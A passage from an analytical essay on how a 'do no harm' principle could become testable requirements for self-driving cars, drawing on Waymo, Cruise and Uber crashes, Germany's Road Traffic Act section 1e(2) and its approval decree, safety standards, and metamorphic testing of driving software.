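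The Waymo collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, infers that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but a car could leave the school zone at 15 mph and reach 17 mph within the next 8 m by accelerating at only 0.8 m/s². It could therefore have obeyed both limits and still sped up at a bad moment. Newton also says the NTSB found no evidence of speeding, but the NTSB's notice contains no such finding.

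Waymo's comparison left out whether the car exercised appropriate caution, given the other children, the crossing guard and the time of day. NHTSA is investigating that question (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026) and will also examine how the cars are meant to behave around schools and what this one did after the impact. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and in June both investigations were still open. The answers appear to have been removed from the public copy of Waymo's reply to NHTSA, so outsiders can't yet see how the software recognises a school zone or a group of children.

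If the car was at fault, it was for not slowing down before the girl appeared. Whether to call that an omission or an act, driving past the queue at 17 mph, is largely a matter of description, and D'Amato and colleagues' duty of care would judge it the same way in either case. The car's behaviour after the impact was clearly better than Cruise's. It stopped in its lane almost immediately and moved to the kerb only after a remote worker in Michigan had called the emergency services and given it directions.

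### How often the choice arises

Nyholm and Smids, whose example Davnall discusses, imagined a heavy truck that leaves its lane and drives straight at a self-driving car, which can escape only by hitting a pedestrian on the pavement. In Los Angeles in September 2026, an SUV crossed a junction at high speed and, while on the wrong side of the road, came at a Waymo, according to the company's report, which The Machine Record reproduces. The Waymo slowed, and the SUV hit it head-on and pushed it back into a streetlight. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The report mentions nobody on the pavement, so the crash involved an oncoming vehicle, as in the example, but not a second potential victim.

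Human drivers also swerve in such moments. In July 2026, a driver in Los Angeles hit a woman pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). The swerve didn't prevent the pedestrian's injury, and it brought a second vehicle into the crash, the kind of result Davnall warns about.

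These cases are too few and too unusual to give a rate. But Waymo's injury figures can be used to estimate a rough upper limit, since a dilemma situation by definition ends with somebody hurt. Its cars had about 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. If every one had involved a choice between victims, there would have been one such choice about every 1.5 million miles. At most 24 of the crashes injured a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, which is about one every 11 million miles. The real frequency of such choices is presumably much lower, because most collisions involve no second possible victim. However, the figures leave out crashes in which a Waymo wasn't touched.

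Even at a frequency this low, the instruction for a dilemma would matter, because a large fleet drives millions of miles a week. But the low frequency does suggest that developers can protect more people through decisions about ordinary driving. In Tempe, the car had about four seconds to act, and the engineers had their chance when they wrote the pause into the software. In Santa Monica, the chance to act came before the girl left the kerb. In San Francisco, the car had already stopped, so it had as much time as it needed.

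A better estimate would need records of the trajectories a car's planner rejected and whom they would have endangered. Crash reports describe only what the car did. If a planner compared the risks to two people and then braked in its lane, the report would read like one about an ordinary emergency stop. In the Santa Monica case, NHTSA asked Waymo for video showing the car's planned paths alongside the predicted movements of the people around it. If a regulator had this material for every injury crash, along with the rejected paths, it could count how often a car had a choice and see which option it took.

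## Whether the principle can be written as an engineering requirement

Records of rejected trajectories would let a regulator see when a car had a choice between victims, but the regulator would still need a standard for judging the choice. Engineers can work with a requirement if it has defined inputs, a measurable result and a test that an unsafe car would fail, but someone would have to add all three to "do no harm".

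One rule that does have them comes from Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the German decree on approving driverless vehicles. It covers a slower vehicle that cuts into the car's lane. The decree treats the vehicle as having entered once it is more than 30 cm over the line. If it was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is greater than:

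v / (2a) + t/2 + r

Here v is the closing speed, a is the car's braking, t is the time the brakes need to reach full force, and r is the reaction time. For an ordinary car, the decree sets a at 6 m/s², t at 0.3 s and r at 0.1 s. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the limit is 1.41 s. An examiner can therefore steer a dummy vehicle into the lane 1.5 s before a collision would occur, and the car fails if it touches the dummy.

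Even this rule settles a conflict between standing passengers and people outside the vehicle. A shuttle with standing passengers brakes at only 2.4 m/s², so its limit is 3.05 s. If a vehicle cuts in with 2 s to spare, an ordinary car must avoid it but the shuttle does not have to. The decree turns this trade-off into a requirement by fixing the numbers.

### The six views as requirements

| What non-maleficence requires | What the car must know | What an examiner would measure | What stays undefined |
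|---|---|---|---|
| Do not steer harm onto anyone | who would be safe if it kept to its expected path | whether it ever turns towards such a person | which path counts as expected, and who counts as uninvolved |
| Cause the least total harm | the chance and severity of every injury on every trajectory | expected harm of the chosen trajectory against the alternatives | how many injuries are as bad as a death |
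| Protect those who did not create the danger | who caused the danger, and whether they could have foreseen it | whether people outside are hurt to spare occupants | the position of passengers and careless pedestrians |
| Drive with the care owed to others | distances, speeds, priority and traffic rules | breaches of a required distance or a traffic rule | which behaviour by others is reasonable to expect |
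| Share risk fairly | everyone's risk on every trajectory | each group's injuries relative to its time on the road | the weights, and the highest acceptable risk |
| Do no more harm than human drivers | nothing extra at the moment of a crash | injuries per mile against a human benchmark | which drivers and which groups to compare |

The duty of care is the easiest to turn into a requirement because a car already measures distances and speeds, but somebody still has to choose the assumptions in the safe-distance formula. The human benchmark also produces a clear number, but only after a fleet has driven millions of miles.

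A ban on steering into one person to spare another is fairly easy to test, despite the philosophical disputes about it. An examiner can put a dummy pedestrian in front of the car and a dummy cyclist in the next lane, then see whether the car ever enters that lane. Disputed cases, such as a road without lane markings, would need separate rules.

Least total harm and fair sharing require far more of the car, since both need a risk estimate for everybody nearby. The Geisslinger cost function shows that engineers can write such a rule down, but an examiner can't tell whether its weights are right by checking the car's arithmetic. To follow the view that people who did not create the danger should be protected, the car would need facts that sensors do not provide, such as why a runner is in the road.

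### Section 1e(2) of the German Road Traffic Act

In 2021, Germany put part of the principle into a statute. Under section 1e(2) of its Road Traffic Act, a driverless vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- (a) it is designed to avoid and reduce harm;
- (b) if it cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority;
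- (c) if it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weigh them by personal characteristics.

Legal interests are the things that the law protects, such as life, health and property.

Clause (a), on avoiding and reducing harm, is the easiest to check. The decree covers avoidance with the cut-in rule and a similar rule for emergency braking, under which the car must not touch a pedestrian crossing at up to 7 km/h or a cyclist crossing at up to 25 km/h. It covers reduction by requiring a car that can no longer avoid a vehicle cutting in to slow down as much as possible, after weighing the danger to its own occupants. An examiner could also test reduction with the pedestrian who steps out 15 m ahead. A car doing 50 km/h that can brake at 7 m/s² should hit the dummy at about 32 km/h, so if it hits at 41 km/h, it has not reduced the harm as far as it could. A car following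 Uber's instruction to slow down only gradually once a collision was certain would have failed such a test.

Clause (b), which puts human life first, works well when the outcomes are certain. A car that must hit either a person or a parked van should hit the van, and an examiner can test this with a dummy. The clause works badly with probabilities. Suppose one trajectory carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, and the only other is certain to break a pedestrian's leg. If life always has priority, the car must break the leg. Hardly anyone would want that, but the clause sets no threshold for how small a risk of death must be before a certain injury outweighs it. The decree requires the car to carry out a "risk weighing" across all the affected legal interests, which suggests that probabilities count, but it doesn't specify their relative weights.

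The German bill bars the system from weighing people by personal characteristics. The government's explanation of the bill, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/27439*, gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples. An examiner can test this clause by running the same emergency twice and changing only the person's age. But the clause covers only what the system is designed to weigh. If a car's cameras detect children later than adults, the car will hit more children without weighing anyone's age. On a literal reading that car still complies with the clause, which is an odd result.

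The clause also applies only once the danger to life is unavoidable. A car may therefore slow down near children, as Bonnefon and colleagues recommend, but must disregard their age when it can no longer avoid endangering somebody. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that the moment when ordinary risk management turns into a dilemma may be hard to identify. A planner with one continuous cost function has no such moment, so its engineers would have to invent one to comply.

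### The missing rule on numbers

None of the three clauses mentions how many people are in danger. Suppose a car can either brake and hit five pedestrians or steer and hit one cyclist. A lawyer could argue that steering satisfies clause (a), because one death is less harm than five. Another could reply that human dignity, as many German lawyers read it, forbids adding lives together. The Ethics Commission had debated this without settling it. Parliament adopted the commission's ban on weighing people by personal characteristics but left out its ban on offsetting victims against one another. If one model steered and another braked, an examiner could not find either in breach.

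The government chose general wording because it thought nobody could settle individual dilemmas in advance, since any list of them would have gaps. It thought an abstract rule was better suited to setting limits for programmers. That is a good argument against listing cases, but it doesn't explain why the government gave no rule about the number of lives at stake. Such a rule, whether "do not count lives" or "spare the larger group", would be as general as "do not weigh lives by age".

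### What the approval authority can check

The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves a vehicle if it meets the technical conditions and the manufacturer has made a binding declaration that it does, according to the text of the Act published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz. When the law was passed, the authority could not check every requirement. The government did not want this to slow the industry down, so it accepted that the declaration would be enough for requirements that were not yet testable during a transitional period. For clauses (b) and (c), approval could then depend largely on the manufacturer's declaration.

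The decree that followed is formally stricter because examiners must test every relevant requirement at least in simulation, including the risk weighing and the rule that people outside the car may not rank below its occupants. But the decree's seven sets of pass criteria cover emergency braking, leaving the lane, following distance, other vehicles' lane changes, cut-ins, the car's own lane changes, and turning or crossing. None of them specifies how a car passes on clause (b) or (c). Manufacturers may also depart from the listed values if they justify and document the change.

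The Act requires a vehicle's keeper to store thirteen kinds of data, including position, speed, acceleration, weather and software version, after accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. The authority can ask for this data after a crash. The data doesn't include the people the car detected or the trajectories it rejected, so investigators could work out how hard a car braked, but not whether it had compared two people first. The manufacturer must also give the authority access to its software and algorithms on request.

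Another clause of section 1e(2) comes closer to a literal "do no harm". When the car is stuck, a remote supervisor can approve or propose a manoeuvre, but the car must not carry it out if it would endanger people in traffic or bystanders. The car must instead enter a minimal risk condition, which under the Act means stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. This prohibition does not leave dilemmas unresolved, because the car can nearly always stay where it is. It still depends on the car detecting the people at risk, so it would not have helped the woman under the Cruise car.

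### Judging the drive or judging the collision

In recommendation 6, Bonnefon and colleagues doubt that anyone can regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash, and they think it may be impermissible anyway to let the car actively choose a particular person to hit. They would instead accept its behaviour in a dilemma by default if it had followed the main ethical and legal principles, including fair distribution of risk, throughout the events that led to the crash, and if no reasonable and practicable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. Developers would record what happened and use it to update the software, sharing data with safety agencies much as airlines do.

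This tests process (how the car drove) rather than outcome (whom it hit). The collisions in Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica support testing process, because the useful questions about them concern the cars' braking, speed and decision to move, not their choice of victim.

Judging single outcomes also rewards luck. In the experiments by Meder and colleagues, twice as many people approved of a swerve when it happened to hit nobody. A developer cannot control luck, so a requirement should not depend on it.

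The difficulty with the process test is the word "reasonable". After almost any crash, someone can name an earlier action that would have prevented it, such as driving at walking pace. To be usable, the test needs a number that the regulator fixes beforehand. One possibility is to limit speed by the distance at which a hidden person might step out. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², a car can stop in time from these speeds:

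| Nearest place where someone could step out | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 15 m ahead | 41 km/h |
| 10 m ahead | 32 km/h |
| 5 m ahead | 20 km/h |

A rule like this has inputs the car can measure and a result an examiner can read from the log. The regulator would still have to decide where and when to apply it. A car that assumed a child might be behind every parked van would rarely exceed 20 km/h in a residential street. That may be appropriate near a school at nine in the morning but too cautious there at midnight.

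Judging a car by its process can't entirely replace judging it by outcomes. Suppose a car has driven impeccably when a lorry sheds its load in front of it, and its software then steers towards a cyclist because hitting her would do the least damage to the bodywork. Its earlier driving doesn't excuse this. Bonnefon and colleagues can reply that the car broke an ethical principle in the last second, which is part of the sequence being judged. But then the test depends on what the principles require in a dilemma, which is the question it was meant to avoid. A sensible division is to judge real crashes mainly by process and to use simulated dilemmas, where luck averages out over thousands of runs, to check the few definite prohibitions before approval, such as the one on weighing lives by age.

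### An error of five centimetres

Any requirement to compare risks also depends on how well the car estimates them. Suppose a planner is programmed to minimise the chance of a serious injury and has two trajectories left. The car can brake in its lane, where it will probably hit a pedestrian, or steer left past a cyclist.

| | Chance of a collision | Chance that a collision causes serious injury | Risk |
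|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 80% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Steer left, as the planner estimates it | 30% | 60% | 0.18 |
| Steer left, with the correct probability | 40% | 60% | 0.24 |

The planner steers left, although braking is the better choice. The two options are equal when the chance of hitting the cyclist is one in three, so an error of about four percentage points is enough to reverse the decision.

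A very small error in the expected clearance can change whether the car should brake. Suppose the planner expects to clear a cyclist by 26 cm, and its predictions of her sideways position have a standard deviation of 50 cm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of hitting her is about 30%. If the true expected clearance is 5 cm smaller, the chance is about 34% and the car should have braked.

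The injury figures are no more reliable. If a collision would seriously injure the pedestrian 22% of the time instead of 25%, the risk from braking falls to 0.176 and the choice reverses again. Knowing a pedestrian's age would improve the estimate, but clause (c) prohibits the car from using age in a dilemma, so some of this uncertainty is unavoidable for a car that complies.

Computers are fast enough to compare the options, but the information arrives late. When the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, the car will reach them about 0.6 s after its reaction time ends if it keeps its speed. A planner that runs ten times a second can make about six more decisions in that time, and the car moves 1.4 m between them. As the cyclist's predicted position shifts by a few centimetres, the preferred trajectory may change from steering to braking and back. A car that starts to swerve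 and then switches to braking could hit both people.

Engineers can make the decision more stable by requiring a margin, such as letting the car leave its lane only if that would at least halve the risk. In the example, the chance of hitting the cyclist would have to be below about 17%, so the car would brake whether the true figure was 30% or 40%. Errors near the new threshold would still change the choice, but a car that steered by mistake there would usually still have lowered the total risk. Although the car would sometimes miss a modest reduction in risk, this protection against errors gives even someone who cares only about total harm a reason to make braking in the lane the default.

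### Planners that contain no written rule

Engineers can write a rule with a margin only if the software has a place for it. Many developers now train planners on recorded and simulated driving. These planners are neural networks whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights set in training, so an inspector who used the power to examine the software would find no line that reads "brake in lane" or "ignore age".

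The philosophers John Basl and Jeff Behrends think machine learning changes what developers have to decide. As Woollard summarises their argument, developers must choose what to concentrate on in training, and teaching a car to respond to trolley cases as a person should might take substantial resources away from other parts of the system. Like Keeling, they would use trolley cases to identify relevant considerations rather than as answers for the car to learn. Basl and Behrends would use those considerations to plan the training.

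The argument is strong because dilemmas are rare, but developers can't avoid the subject by leaving dilemmas out of the training data. A car that meets one will still do something, and nobody will have chosen what it does. It may repeat behaviour learned from examples of different situations, such as swerving around a cardboard box.

Developers can also add written checks to a learned planner. The network proposes trajectories, and a separate program rejects any that break a fixed rule, such as keeping a minimum distance from cyclists. An inspector can read that program and test it separately from the network. This approach suits the duty of care and a ban on entering an occupied lane, since both rule trajectories out. It works less well for comparing injuries, because the checking program would need its own estimates of everyone's risk, with the same errors as the network's. The dilemma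 also remains, because developers still have to specify what the car does when the checks reject every trajectory.

### What safety standards ask for

Industry standards mostly concern how a company finds and controls dangers, and leave the choice between victims alone.

| Standard | Subject | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | dangers caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems | second, December 2018 |
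| ISO 21448 | dangers that arise although nothing is broken | first full edition, June 2022 |
| UL 4600 | the argument that the whole automated vehicle is acceptably safe | third, March 2023 |
| ISO 39003 | guidance on ethical considerations in designing the vehicle | first, 2023 |

Under ISO 26262, engineers list hazards, such as brakes that don't respond to the planner, and rate each one by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and whether anyone could still control the car. The ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest. For level D hardware, the standard recommends a target of less than one dangerous random failure in a hundred million hours. This requirement is very clear, but it doesn't address whom a working car hits.

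ISO 21448 covers the kind of failure seen in Tempe, where the computers worked as designed but the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian. Companies look for situations that trigger such failures, reduce the danger in those they find, and collect evidence that few remain undiscovered. UL 4600, whose drafting Koopman led, requires a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. An assessor can reject an argument that has gaps, but the standard doesn't set a minimum for how safely the car must drive. ISO 39003, the only one of the four devoted to ethics, tells manufacturers what to consider when designing how a car makes decisions but doesn't prescribe what the decisions should be.

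German law gives the first two standards some force. When a company justifies a departure from the decree's listed test values, following ISO 26262 meets the requirement to use state-of-the-art methods. For the analysis of dangerous situations, the decree relies on a preliminary version of ISO 21448 from 2019. It still cited that version after it was amended in May 2026, almost four years after the full standard had replaced the preliminary one.

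In the collisions described so far, these standards would have helped more people than any rule for dilemmas. But a company could satisfy all four without telling anyone what its car does when it must hit either a pedestrian or a cyclist.

### Testing without a known right answer

Testers normally compare a program's output with the correct result, but people disagree about what the correct result is in a dilemma. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing two runs of the same program. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a calculator gives the same sine for 1.3 and π − 1.3. If the results differ, at least one is wrong. Mayne and colleagues used a similar idea when they swapped the men and women in a question to a language model.

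*Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cars. It draws four principles from the Moral Machine, the German Ethics Commission and psychological theories of human values, and turns each into a relation that software can check.

| Principle | What the scene contains | The car fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people equally | the same emergency twice, with a person's age, sex, height or skin tone changed | it behaves differently |
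| Put people before animals | a person and an animal | it is at least as likely to hit the person |
| Minimise casualties | more people in one lane than in the other | it hits more people than were in the emptier lane |
| Consider traffic rules | pedestrians who obey the rules in one lane, and pedestrians who break them in the other | it is at least as likely to hit those who obey |

The program starts with a written description of a scene that specifies the map, the car, and each pedestrian's appearance, position and speed. It changes one attribute to make a second scene, runs both in a simulator and checks whether the relation holds. It stores any violation and uses the scenes that pass to guide further changes.

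Tang and colleagues tested one system, the driving software built into the commercial simulator VIRES VTD, and described two violations. In the first, the car approached a crossing too fast to stop (at 100 km/h, for example), with a woman ahead and a girl in the left lane. It tended to spare the woman and hit the girl. In the second, it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar.

Neither result shows much about cars on the road. The software came with the simulator, and nobody claimed it could handle dilemmas. In the description of the first case, the woman is always ahead and the girl always to the left, so the car may have tended to steer left. To show that age mattered, the researchers would have had to report results with their positions swapped. The second case looks worse for the software, since clause (b) also puts people before animals. But hitting a boar at 100 km/h can injure a car's occupants,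 so even there the right answer is less obvious than the relation implies.

The method is better than this first trial, provided that the relations express something people agree on. Equal treatment meets that condition in Germany, where it is the law, but minimising casualties does not. A car that always brakes in its lane will fail the casualty relation whenever the larger group is ahead, although several of the views about non-maleficence require the car to brake in its lane even then. The relation about traffic rules rests on a survey in which 86% of respondents would hit a girl crossing on red rather than an elderly woman crossing on green. The girl was straight ahead and the woman was in the lane the car would have to swerve into, so many respondents may have preferred to stay on course. The relation would also have the car hit a child because of a mistake she was too young to understand.

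Paired scenes are probably the best available test for clause (c), since they work on both learned and written planners and require no agreement about whom to hit. They would also reveal whether a car endangers children because it detects them late. Tang and colleagues cite a study in which perception models failed to detect children at a rate 20.14% higher than adults on average. An examiner would have to allow for small differences in the car's path and compare how often it hits each person over many runs. If the car hit adults in 50% of runs and children in 60%, the examiner would need about 390 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The German decree sets a minimum of three variations for the scenarios that a manufacturer has identified as dangerous.
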